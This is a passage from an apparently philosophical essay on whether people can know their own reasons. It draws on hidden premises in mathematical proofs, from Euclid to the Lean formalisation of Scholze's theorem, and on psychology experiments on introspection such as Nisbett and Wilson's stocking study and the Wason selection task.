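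Berker accepts that this requirement is plausible but denies that it yields the third premise. Safety rules out a false belief in a similar case. If the woman stops feeling cold and stops believing that she feels cold in the same millisecond, she has no false belief at the later moment. Her earlier belief could then be safe even though the feeling was about to end. To exclude this, Williamson has to assume that a person's beliefs about a feeling can fail to match it even when she reflects perfectly. Anyone who thinks that feelings are luminous will reject that assumption. Berker thinks that another version of Williamson's argument, which uses degrees of confidence, begs the question in a similar way.

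Berker's objection shows that safety alone doesn't establish the third premise, but it doesn't show that people's beliefs match their feelings so exactly. In *Are we luminous?*, Amia Srinivasan defends the premise by reworking Williamson's case for it. In *Anti-luminosity*, Murali Ramachandran rejects Williamson's argument but offers a separate counterexample to the principle that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that she knows it. So introspection for knowledge may fail even if Williamson's argument is unsound.

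None of this refutes positive introspection for belief. Suppose passengers slowly fill the platform and Ana gradually stops believing that her train is cancelled. If an argument like Williamson's works for belief, there is a moment when she still believes it but can't know that she does. But she may correctly believe that she does. The failure in this argument also occurs during a gradual change, whereas Ana misidentified her reason when nothing about her belief was borderline.

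Jenkins (2018) argues in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness* that mental events and processes might be luminous even if no significant mental state is. Inferring is a mental process, so perhaps Ana can't infer something without being in a position to know that she is inferring. Even then, she might not be in a position to know which premises she is inferring it from.

Berker's defence is also harder to extend to reasons. Feeling cold and believing that one feels cold are plausibly bound together, at least for someone paying attention, but a belief about what caused another belief is much less plausibly bound to the actual cause.

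## Unnoticed premises in mathematical proofs

We often have only a person's word for what she reasoned from, but mathematicians write their arguments down, so a reader can check line by line whether the stated premises are enough for the conclusion. Some famous proofs need a premise that their authors never stated, and expert readers missed the omission for years or even centuries.

### Two circles that might not meet

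The first proposition of Euclid's *Elements*, from about 300 BC, shows how to construct an equilateral triangle on a given line AB. The proof, which Clark University's *Proposition 1* gives in full, goes roughly like this:

1. Draw a circle with centre A that passes through B, and another with centre B that passes through A.
2. Draw lines to A and B from a point C where the circles cut one another.
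3. AC equals AB, because both are radii of the first circle. BC equals AB, because both are radii of the second.
4. Things that equal the same thing equal one another, so the three lines are equal and the triangle is equilateral.

Step 2 assumes that the circles have a point in common. Euclid's postulates let him join two points with a line, extend a line, and draw a circle around any centre. They also state that all right angles are equal and that two straight lines meet if they lean towards each other. Only the last, the parallel postulate, provides a meeting point, and it isn't about circles.

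The postulates can't guarantee that C exists, as a plane containing only points with rational coordinates (ratios of whole numbers) shows. If A is at (0, 0) and B is at (1, 0), the first circle is x² + y² = 1 and the second is (x − 1)² + y² = 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = 1/2, so y² = 3/4 and y must be √3/2 or −√3/2. Neither is rational, so the circles cross without sharing a point in this plane.

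Euclid's five postulates all hold in this plane. For example, lines that aren't parallel meet, because finding where they cross takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which turn rational numbers into rational numbers. Yet no point in the plane forms an equilateral triangle with A and B. If the proposition followed from the postulates, it would be true wherever they hold, so the proof must need another premise. A drawing would not reveal the problem, because points such as (3/5, 4/5) lie so densely on the first circle that it has no visible gaps.

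A missing premise is easy to misstate even after someone notices it. Clark University suggests a postulate that two circles intersect if their radii add up to more than the distance between their centres. This is false as worded, because a small circle can lie inside a large one without touching it. *Proof-checking Euclid* (2017) uses the axiom that if one circle has a point inside another and a point outside it, the two circles share a point.

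Ancient critics looked for gaps in this proof. Zeno of Sidon, an Epicurean philosopher, objected that the lines from A and B might merge before they reached C, which would leave a triangle with only two equal sides. Heath's commentary on the *Elements* mentions a further objection, that two circles might share an arc. Both objections assume that the circles meet.

In lectures published in 1882, the German mathematician Moritz Pasch showed that geometers also relied on unstated assumptions about order, such as which points lie between which others. One is that a line that enters a triangle through one side, and misses the corners, must leave through another side. Nobody can draw a counterexample, so geometers could read this off a diagram without noticing the assumption. Pasch held that a proof should still work for a reader who ignores the diagram and the meanings of the geometrical words,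 and so can use only the premises in the text.

### Why Frege wanted a new notation

Frege made a similar demand of arithmetic in *Begriffsschrift* (1879). He wanted to know how far arithmetic could be derived from logic alone, and he began with the idea of order in a sequence. To keep intuition out, he had to leave no gaps between steps, but he found ordinary language too imprecise as the relations became more complex. He therefore invented a notation, mainly to test chains of inference and expose "every presupposition that tries to sneak in unnoticed". He compared it to a microscope, which is less versatile than the eye but much sharper for certain scientific work.

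Using such a notation can reveal premises that reflection misses. Someone who rereads her own proof judges each step with the same knowledge that led her to take it, so if she can picture the circles crossing, step 2 will look fine every time. In a formal system, she can write a new line only if a stated rule produces it from the form of earlier lines. She would find no lines that yield "some point is on both circles", however obvious the statement seemed to her.

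A premise can be stated explicitly and still be false. In a later work, Frege relied on the principle that for any concept there is an object containing exactly the things that fall under it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zermelo's Axiomatization of Set Theory*, he thought mathematicians already used this principle widely, if only implicitly. Bertrand Russell showed that it leads to a contradiction by considering the collection of all collections that don't contain themselves. Because Frege had made the principle explicit, Russell could identify it as the source of the contradiction.

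### Proofs as public arguments

A proof, however, is a public argument, not a record of what its author thought. Frege separated the question of how a person arrived at a proposition from the question of how to give it the most secure foundation, and wrote that the first may have different answers for different people. Authors also leave out assumptions on purpose. *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (Commelin and Topaz, 2023) mentions papers that never state that all rings are commutative, because everyone in the field assumes it, and papers that skip "trivial" conditions, such as a number being positive, to spare the reader.

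A missing premise therefore shows that an author was mistaken about their own reasoning only if their belief depended on that premise and they thought either that it didn't or that the stated premises were enough.

Some of Euclid's gaps may be mere omissions. *A formal system for Euclid's Elements* (2008) points out that he cites the parallel postulate to justify certain intersection points in Proposition I.44, but not in I.42 and I.45, where he needs a similar justification. He had the premise and knew how to use it, so he may not have bothered to cite it every time.

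Euclid had no suitable postulate to cite for the claim that the two circles in Proposition I.1 cut one another, but he stated the claim, so he knew he was using it. He would be wrong about his premises only if he thought the claim followed from his postulates. He may instead have regarded a diagram as a legitimate source of such facts, and we can't tell from the proof alone which he believed. The evidence of a mistake is stronger for later readers who admired the *Elements* as a model of strict deduction, because they believed that its stated premises were enough.

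### The axiom of choice

In 1904, the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo stated the axiom of choice, which others had been using without comment: for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a function that picks one member from each. The axiom isn't needed when a rule provides the function. From any collection of pairs of numbers, for example, one can take the smaller number in each pair. But *The Axiom of Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that when the pairs consist of arbitrary sets of numbers, it is far from obvious how to choose one set from each pair.

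Zermelo used the axiom of choice to prove that every set can be well-ordered, meaning arranged so that each non-empty part of it has a first member. Émile Borel objected that no mathematician would accept such a proof. *Nikolay Luzin, his students, adversaries, and defenders* (2017) quotes a passage in which he extends the objection to any argument that makes uncountably many arbitrary choices, and places such arguments outside mathematics. René Baire and Henri Lebesgue largely sided with Borel, while Jacques Hadamard defended Zermelo. According to Felscher's *Cinq Lettres and the Borel universe* (1997), Borel and the other three exchanged letters about the proof in December 1904 and published them the next year.

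Yet French analysts had routinely used weaker forms of the axiom in their own work. A standard example is the proof that a countable union of countable sets is countable. A set is countable if one can list its members as first, second, third and so on, so that each appears somewhere in the list. For simplicity, suppose that the sets A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are all infinite and have no members in common:

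1. Each set is countable, so its members can be listed.
2. Write the list for A₁ as the first row of a grid, the list for A₂ as the second row, and so on.
3. Go through the grid diagonally: first member of row 1; second member of row 1, first of row 2; third of row 1, second of row 2, first of row 3; and so on.
4. This reaches every member of every set after finitely many steps, so it is a list of the whole union.

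The hidden choice is in step 2. Step 1 establishes that each set has at least one list, but an infinite set has many, and step 2 uses a particular one for every set at once. One could choose lists for three sets one after another, but choosing them for infinitely many sets requires either a rule or the axiom of countable choice, which allows arbitrary choices from a sequence of non-empty sets. If the nth set consists of the fractions with denominator n, one rule is to list 0, 1/n, −1/n, 2/n, −2/n and so on, though repeated values such as 1/2 and 2/4 must be skipped. In general, the sets come with no such rule. *A positive function with vanishing Lebesgue integral in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory* (2017) describes such sets as countable but "not counted".

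Any proof that a countable union of countable sets is countable needs some form of the axiom of choice. Solomon Feferman and Azriel Levy found a model in which the other standard axioms of set theory hold but the real numbers are a countable union of countable sets. Georg Cantor proved without using choice that the real numbers are uncountable, so the theorem is false in that model. The rational plane shows in the same way that Euclid's triangle construction needs an additional premise.

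Lebesgue's theory of measure, published two years before Zermelo's paper, is also affected. It extends the idea of length to complicated sets, and one of its central claims is that the measure of a union of countably many non-overlapping sets is the sum of their measures. *Fermat, Leibniz, Euler, and the gang* (2014) explains that this claim fails in the Feferman–Levy model. Every countable set has measure zero, so if the claim held there, the whole real line would also have measure zero.

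This is stronger evidence than Euclid's proof that someone can be mistaken about their own premises. An author who leaves out a premise to save space would accept it if someone pointed it out. But Baire, Borel and Lebesgue held that a mathematical object exists only if one can define it uniquely, which would exclude an arbitrary choice of infinitely many lists. Lebesgue had doubts even about choosing one element from a set when nobody could specify which. He was much like the imagined logician who rejects modus ponens but keeps reasoning by it. According to Schechter, Lebesgue later rejected an article by the logician Alfred Tarski because an implication between two false statements was of no interest.

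The case against Borel is weaker. He objected to uncountably many choices, so he could make countably many without contradicting what he had said. Even if a theorem needs countable choice, someone who believed it may not have relied on that axiom in thought. An analyst might have pictured each countable set as coming with a specified list of its members, but then he relied on a different unstated premise, which is false of countable sets in general. One could also call choice a rule of inference, since Carroll's regress shows that not everything an argument depends on can be a premise, but then the analyst was wrong about the rule he used.

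The letters of Hadamard and Baire hint at how mathematicians actually reasoned. Hadamard compares two claims. The first is that for every number x, there are numbers y that no algebraic equation with whole-number coefficients links to x. The second is that there is a function that gives a suitable y for every x. He says one could construct such a function, but he wouldn't take the trouble before using the second claim, and he believes many mathematicians wouldn't either. If he was right about them, they moved from "every x has a suitable y" to "there is a function that picks a suitable y for every x" without looking for a rule.

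### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Computers can now enforce the kind of explicitness Frege wanted. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a user writes definitions and proofs in a formal language, and the program checks that every step follows. A user who wants to rely on a statement she has not yet proved can write "sorry" in place of the proof, which leaves a visible record that the proof is missing.

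In *Liquid tensor experiment*, in December 2020, Peter Scholze challenged mathematicians to formalise a theorem he and Dustin Clausen had proved about "liquid vector spaces". The theorem was the technical basis for their plan to treat much of analysis by algebraic methods. Scholze thought it might be his most important so far, but he had "some small lingering doubts", and he believed nobody else had dared to check the details. He also knew he could be persuasive when he was wrong. He had twice received full marks for an incorrect solution in selection exams for the mathematical olympiad, and some top mathematicians had once accepted a proof of his that contained a fatal mistake.

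Commelin (2023) describes the formalisation project, which he led, in *Liquid Tensor Experiment*. It began with Theorem 9.4, the part that worried Scholze, and about 15 contributors had a formal proof of it within six months. Scholze then reported that the original argument was correct apart from "some usual slight imprecisions". One problem with quotient norms (a way of measuring size after treating certain elements as equal) had him "sweating a little bit", and a hypothesis in a supporting lemma also needed correction. These flaws in the written argument are hardly evidence that Scholze was wrong about himself, because he had asked for the formalisation in case he had made such slips.

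The project also showed that the theorem needed less than its written proof used. That proof relied on algebraic constructions called Breen–Deligne resolutions, and proving that these exist takes technical results from homotopy theory, which nobody had yet formalised in Lean. The Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment* update reports that a simpler construction by Saunders Mac Lane has the two properties that matter and, together with a new lemma, can replace the resolutions. Scholze and Clausen did use the resolutions, so the fact that they could have managed without them doesn't mean they misidentified their premises. Ana likewise reasoned from the platform, even if the snow would have been enough.

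*Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Lean community, 2022) reports that the team finished formalizing the whole theorem in Lean on 14 July 2022. Scholze said that his confidence in the argument changed radically during the first half of the project, when Commelin followed his manuscript line by line, and that the second half added nothing because he was already certain. But Lean can check only the definitions and steps that people give it. Commelin and Topaz point out that the formal statement would have been trivially true if someone had defined one symbol in the theorem to always mean zero. They add that nobody can prove that a mathematician's mental picture matches even the version on paper.

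Scholze's discoveries about his own proof bear more directly on self-knowledge. The theorem is about real numbers, but the proof moves to series with whole-number coefficients, which produce real numbers much as decimal digits do. In his challenge, Scholze explained that his theory builds its objects from finite sets, which suits these series but not the real numbers. He also wondered whether his prejudices as a number theorist had guided him, and asked whether anyone could prove the theorem without leaving the real numbers.

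Half a year later, he said that when he wrote the challenge he "did not understand why the argument worked", or why the move to these series was necessary. While the team was formalising a lemma from convex geometry, he realised that the key was to turn a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about integers. (A shape is convex if it contains every straight line segment between two of its points.) The series do have the advantage he described in his first explanation. But he had written a proof that was correct in all but small details, and had thought hard about why it took the route it did, without recognising what he later considered the main reason it worked.

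## What people can report about the causes of their choices

People explain why they chose a flat or a film within seconds, and nobody checks their answers, whereas Scholze spent months looking for the reason his proof worked while colleagues checked every line. Psychologists can check these everyday explanations by changing one feature of the situation for some people and not for others. If the two groups then choose differently, the feature had an effect, and the psychologists can see whether anyone mentions it when explaining their choice.

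### Products and processes

The best-known case against such answers comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They accept that a person knows many things about herself that an observer doesn't, such as what she is attending to, how she feels and what she plans to do. These are products of mental processes. They doubt that she has direct access to the higher processes themselves, meaning those that lead from a stimulus to a judgment, a choice or a solution. They make three claims:

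- People often can't report accurately how a particular stimulus affected such a response. Sometimes they don't even know that the stimulus, the response or the process occurred.
- When asked about such an effect, people may not consult a memory of what happened. They may instead judge how plausible it is that a stimulus of that kind would cause a response of that kind.
- Their reports are sometimes correct, but only because a plausible theory happens to fit the case.

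When a man says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that his worst enemies were not at this one. The check is the only step that uses information an observer wouldn't have.

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, object that Nisbett and Wilson never define the processes that people can't report, and that they state their view in a way that no evidence could refute. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own examples, an acquaintance said that he had remembered his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They replied that this was an intermediate result, and that he still hadn't described the process that produced it. By that standard, anything a person reports counts as a result rather than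 a process, so no report could be evidence against their view.

The objection matters less if we ask only whether people can identify what influenced them. Ana could have answered her friend's question by saying that the empty platform made her think the train was cancelled, even if she had no idea how her mind got from one to the other. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments are about influences of this kind.

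### Stockings, detergent and a swinging cord

Nisbett and Wilson showed four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row to 52 passers-by who thought they were taking part in a consumer survey, and asked each person which pair was of the best quality and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewer asked whether it might have had an effect, virtually everyone said no.

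In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which was meant to bring the brand Tide to mind. Across eight such cues, memorising the relevant pair raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

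If 10 per cent would have said "Tide" anyway, about half of those who said it after the cue did not need the cue, and their explanations may have been right. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. But their answers were only weakly related to the actual effect. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for one the number who did was 2.44 times the estimated number of people influenced.

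The psychologist Norman Maier had found something similar in 1931. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier would casually set a cord in motion while walking around the room, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Yet fewer than a third of the solvers mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier also showed some people a useless hint first, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them said the twirling weight had helped and the moving cord had not.

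Ericsson and Simon (1980) note in *Verbal Reports as Data* that, in the same experiment, everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint, while those who described a single step did not remember it. They suggest that the hint led the second group to the solution so directly that it was in mind too briefly to report. This explains the omissions, but the answers about the useless hint were still inaccurate. People who can't remember what helped them may well choose whichever hint seems more likely to have helped, as Nisbett and Wilson say they do.

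People can also get the direction of an influence backwards. Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two versions of an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one version and rigid and intolerant in the other, but his accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same. Most students who saw the friendly version found these features attractive, while most who saw the other found them irritating. So their opinion of him had affected how they judged these features. But students who disliked him denied this, and said that the features had made them like him less.

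Nisbett and Wilson say they chose many of these situations because they expected people to be wrong, so we can't infer from the studies how often people are wrong in general. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were generally no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### Comparing people with observers

If people explain themselves by judging what is plausible, someone who was not there should be able to give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Each reader judged the applicant and said how the details had affected her judgments. Observers who had not seen a file guessed how each detail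 would affect their own judgments.

Nisbett and Wilson report the results as correlations, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| Judgment | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |

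Readers were accurate about intelligence, where our culture has clear rules about what should count, but observers were just as accurate. For the other three judgments, readers and observers were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct report doesn't show awareness of an influence unless it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows only the general situation. This standard is equally useful for a language model that explains an answer after giving it.

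Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, object to the inference that people lack access to the causes of their judgments because their explanations resemble observers' guesses. The objection works for judgments of intelligence, because a reader may have noticed that the academic record impressed her while an observer correctly guessed that it would. It works less well for judgments of liking, where readers and observers made the same mistakes, which would be unlikely if they had different sources of information.

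Smith and Miller argue that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests, and that a reanalysis of Nisbett and Bellows's data gives clear evidence of access. Averages can hide some self-knowledge. Suppose every reader exaggerated the effect of the spilled coffee, but those it had affected more also reported a larger effect. The average report would be wrong even though the readers knew something about themselves. Because each reader saw only one version of the file, the experiment could not measure how much a detail had affected any one reader.

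### What people can still remember

Ericsson and Simon agree that participants in Nisbett and Wilson's studies were often guessing, but they blame the questions. In their model, people can report what they attended to if it is still in short-term memory, which holds about four familiar items, or if they can retrieve it from long-term memory. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head attends to the carried 3 and the subtotal 315, and can report them. Someone who adds 3 and 4 recalls 7 directly, so she has no intermediate steps to report. Once practice makes a task automatic, people stop attending to its steps and can no longer report them.

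The timing and wording of a question affect how reliable the answer is. A person who thinks aloud reports what she is attending to at that moment. If an experimenter instead asks her at the end of a long session how she did the tasks, she may have to work out an answer from partial memories and her ideas about how people do such tasks. If she says yes to a leading question, such as whether she used a certain subgoal, that is weaker evidence than if she had mentioned the subgoal unprompted.

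Nisbett and Wilson also relied on stories of sudden insight, such as Henri Poincaré's report that a mathematical idea came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus. Ericsson and Simon reply that such stories are often written down years later. In a 1937 experiment, people thought aloud while solving block puzzles, and some announced sudden insights, but the recordings always contained the earlier steps that led to them.

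On Ericsson and Simon's account, the shoppers in the stocking study would have failed to report the effect of position because they never attended to it. Delay can't explain the failure, because the interviewer asked her question as soon as people had chosen. Ericsson and Simon therefore agree with Nisbett and Wilson about the stocking study, but the two pairs disagree about how much of ordinary thinking works the same way.

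### Asking for a cause and asking for a justification

In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues published *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, in which people explained choices they had not made. The 120 participants looked at fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26 per cent of these switches. When they missed one, they explained the choice as if it were their own, and some praised features that the woman they had chosen lacked, such as earrings.

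In a supermarket in 2010, Hall, Johansson and colleagues secretly switched the jams and teas that shoppers had chosen. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness. Later experiments used a similar trick with people's own arguments.

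Liking the earrings can't have caused someone to choose a woman who wore none. But the participant may have been describing what she liked about the photograph in her hand. People can take "Why did you choose that?", like "How do you know?", as a request for a justification, and a person who gives one may leave out the cause of her choice without saying anything false about her reasons.

This defence works fairly well for the stockings. A shopper may be like Bortolotti's Sylvia, who was right about her reason though wrong about the stockings. Position may have made a pair look better to the shopper, but leaving that out doesn't make her answer false. She could also truthfully answer no to the direct question if she took the interviewer to be asking whether she had counted being on the right in the stockings' favour. The worried glances suggest that some people did hear it as an odd question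 of this kind. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish.

But the shopper may instead be like Bortolotti's Roberto, who cited a reason he hadn't acted on. The study can't distinguish these possibilities, because nobody recorded how the stockings looked to her before she chose. It shows that people overlook a cause of their choices, but not that they misstate their reasons.

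The defence is much weaker for the teacher's accent, because the experimenters asked students directly about causes. They asked whether liking the teacher had influenced the ratings, and students got the direction of the influence wrong.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in *Philosophy*, defends introspection on related grounds. It argues that sceptics who cite the stocking case look for the psychological causes of a decision process rather than at the process itself, and that they confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back. On this view, a shopper might introspect the process of comparing the pairs and choosing one, but not what caused her choice. The error would then not be one of introspection, but she would still give a wrong answer if asked for the cause.

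### Recovering how a person chose

In a fairer test, researchers would ask people about influences they had a chance to notice, and would measure those influences separately for each person. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five such studies with 1,144 people in the United States.

In the first two studies, each participant made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes. A table described both homes on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. In the third study, participants chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. Participants knew to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that anyone would ask them about it.

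In the standard model of such choices, a person multiplies each home's score on each attribute by a weight for how much they care about that attribute, adds up the results, and picks the home with the higher total. People often simplify this by using only one attribute, or by giving equal weight to every attribute they consider. They may also consider only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. Combining the three ways of weighting with the two ways of comparing gives six methods.

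To see how choices can reveal the method, suppose homes differ only in size and kitchen, each scored from 0 to 1. In the first pair, home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 0.8. In the second pair, A scores 0.7 and 0.1, and B scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Method | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.6 for size and 0.3 for kitchen | A (0.60 against 0.54) | B (0.57 against 0.45) |
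| Equal weights | B (1.3 against 1.1) | B (1.4 against 0.8) |
| Size only | A | A |

Each method predicts a different pattern of choices. Telling the methods apart takes many more pairs when there are nine attributes and people don't always choose consistently. Morris and colleagues used a computer to find the weights and method that best fitted each person's choices. They checked the procedure on simulated choosers whose weights and methods they knew. Only 40 per cent of participants used the standard method, although earlier studies of self-knowledge had assumed everyone did. A person who correctly said she had considered only size might therefore have looked mistaken in those studies.

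After choosing, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of the three shortcuts and rated how well each matched what they had done. They answered a separate question about how one *should* choose, which made them less likely to justify their choices when the researchers wanted a description.

The researchers calculated the correlation between the nine weights each person reported and the nine recovered from that person's choices. It averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified all three shortcuts correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected by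 chance.

Individuals ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Those who rated themselves as more introspective were not reliably more accurate.

The last two studies compared these people with observers. Each observer saw all the choices that one participant had made, and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights and method accurately. This is a harder comparison than Nisbett and Bellows's, whose observers had only a brief description of each detail. Even so, the participants did better. Their average correlation for homes was 0.80, compared with about 0.63 for observers, and for films it was 0.57, compared with about 0.32. They were also more likely to identify the whole method correctly.

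Participants had some information that observers lacked, but it need not have come from introspecting the process. A participant may have known for years, for example, that she hates small homes. Morris and colleagues think such prior knowledge can't explain the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when their background resembled the chooser's. They accept that neither finding settles the matter. They suggest using subtle visual cues to change how people choose, in a way that nobody would expect, then testing whether people can report the change.

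They also asked decision scientists to predict the results for homes. The 147 whose answers they analysed expected an average correlation of 0.44 for the weights. The highest prediction, made by three of them, was 0.80. But the experts were right about the method. They expected 36 per cent of people to identify it correctly, and the two studies found 35 and 36 per cent.

These results don't contradict the stocking study. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that were listed in a table and that people had good reason to consider. They put the two homes in random order and did not ask whether position mattered. A participant could have accurately reported how much weight she gave each attribute and still been unaware that she tended to favour the home on one side.

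### When reports are accurate

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to identify a cause correctly when it comes easily to mind, is plausible, and has few plausible alternatives. If a stranger walks up to a man, hits him and leaves, the man will know why he dislikes the stranger. They also expected accuracy where people have learned explicit rules. In studies of stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, experts reported how much weight they gave to different pieces of information. Their reports differed seriously from the weights they used, but nearly always corresponded to them to some extent. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the experts were reciting their training, and proposed asking a stockbroker what weights his neighbour used. If his answer about the neighbour matched his own decisions as well as his report about himself did, that report would not be evidence of introspection.

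People also report the causes of their choices better when they attend to how they are choosing and report their thoughts at the time. Morris and colleagues had told people to attend in this way, which Nisbett and Wilson had allowed might help. Ericsson and Simon describe experiments in which people wrote down their thoughts while an experimenter rewarded certain responses. In one, people's behaviour changed on the trial when they first wrote down a correct idea about what earned the reward. In another, it changed earlier, while they were still trying out ideas they weren't sure of. Earlier researchers had concluded that people learned without noticing the connection between response and reward, but they had often asked only vague questions after the experiment was over.

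People are likely to miss influences that seem irrelevant or don't stand out, such as the order in which they see things or a speaker's tone of voice. Nisbett and Wilson add that people may also miss the influence of things that don't happen. For example, an acquaintance's lack of friendliness may lead someone to sense correctly that he dislikes her, but she may explain her impression by something he did. Ana's empty platform is this kind of influence, because she was struck by the absence of the usual passengers. The snow, by contrast, was falling in front of her and is a well-known reason for trains to stop.

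## What people report about how they solved logical problems

Logical problems have right answers that depend on their structure, whereas no rule of logic determines which home someone should choose. So a psychologist can change one word of a logical problem, work out how the right answer changes, and see whether people's answers and explanations change with it.

### Four cards and a rule

Peter Wason devised the best-known problem of this kind, the selection task, in 1966. Lucas (2007) describes the standard version in *Relevance and Rationalisation in the Wason Selection Task*. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show A, D, 3 and 7. The rule is "If a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other." Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

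Only a card with an A on one side and a number other than 3 on the other would break the rule:

- A might have another number on the back, so you must turn it over.
- D can't break the rule, which says nothing about cards with a D.
- 3 can't break the rule either. If there is an A on the back, the card fits the rule. If there isn't, the rule still holds, because it doesn't say that only an A can go with a 3.
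- 7 might have an A on the back, so you must turn it over.

The answer is therefore A and 7, but fewer than 10 per cent of people give it. Most choose A and 3, or A alone.

Wason first thought that people were trying to prove the rule true, since A and 3 are the cards that could be examples of it. But the rule also mentions those two cards, so people may have picked them for that reason alone. In 1973, Jonathan Evans and his colleague Lynch separated these explanations by adding "not" to the rule. If the rule is "If a card has an A on one side, it does not have a 3 on the other", only a card with an A and a 3 would break it, so the right cards are A and 3. A person looking for examples of this rule would choose A and 7. A person who simply picks the cards the rule mentions would choose A and 3, and would be right without considering what could break the rule.

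| Rule | Cards the rule names | Right cards |
|---|---|---|
| If A, then 3 | A and 3 | A and 7 |
| If A, then not 3 | A and 3 | A and 3 |
| If not A, then 3 | A and 3 | D and 7 |
| If not A, then not 3 | A and 3 | D and 3 |

Evans and Lynch found that people tended to choose the named cards whether or not the rule contained "not", a pattern now called matching bias. In one of Lucas's experiments, 60 per cent of students chose the named number when the rule had the first form, and 63 per cent when it had the second. Only 10 per cent chose the other number in either case. But matching does not explain all their choices, because when the rule had the third form, 60 per cent correctly chose the letter it did not name, and 43 per cent chose the one it did.

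### The same cards for different reasons

An earlier study by Goodwin and Wason had suggested that people understood their own choices. When the rule did not contain "not", people who chose the right cards said they were trying to show that the rule was false, while those who made the usual mistakes said they were trying to show that it was true.

Wason and Evans (1975) then gave the same people both "if A then 3" and "if A then not 3", and asked them to justify their choices. People chose much the same cards for both rules, but they spoke of proving the first rule true and the second, for which the named cards are the right choice, false. Wason and Evans concluded that people had chosen cards through an unconscious tendency to match those named in the rule, and had then found reasons to suit their choices.

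Someone who says she turned over the 3 because an A behind it would break the second rule has given a good reason. But if she chose cards by looking for what could break a rule, she should have chosen the 7 when she met the first rule. The word "not" in the second rule may have helped her. A rule that forbids a combination may bring that combination to mind, so she might really have reasoned as she said. In that case, it would be a coincidence that her reasoning led her to the same cards as matching.

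In another experiment the next year, Evans and Wason gave separate groups different solutions to a reasoning problem, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked people to justify it. People tended to find reasons for the solution they were given, and were generally very confident in those reasons. So people can readily produce a logical-sounding reason for an answer they did not reach by that reasoning. This doesn't show that they do the same when explaining their own answers, because nobody in this experiment had to say how they had reached a solution.

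### What people think about while they choose

People might have invented the reasons they gave in 1975 only when asked for them. So in two experiments published in 2005, Lucas and her supervisor, Linden Ball, had people think aloud while they worked. Evans had tried this earlier, but with only three to five people in each condition.

In the first experiment, 30 students worked on all four forms of the rule. The researchers counted how often each student mentioned the visible and hidden sides of each card. They left out mentions of the visible side made while students announced their final choices, since these would have inflated the count for the chosen cards. On average, students mentioned the hidden side 0.98 times for a card they went on to choose and 0.16 times for a card they rejected.

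When students talked about what might be on a hidden side, 64 per cent of their remarks were about the letter or number named in the rule, and 35 per cent were about its absence, such as "not a 3". They hardly ever mentioned a specific alternative, such as a 7. This helps to explain why the reasons people gave in the earlier study changed. Someone who imagines a 3 on the back of the A has imagined a card that fits "if A then 3" but breaks "if A then not 3", so she talks about proving the first rule true and the second false.

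The recordings show that students thought about hidden sides while solving the problem, so a student who mentioned such a thought afterwards need not have made it up. She could still be wrong that the thought led her to choose the card.

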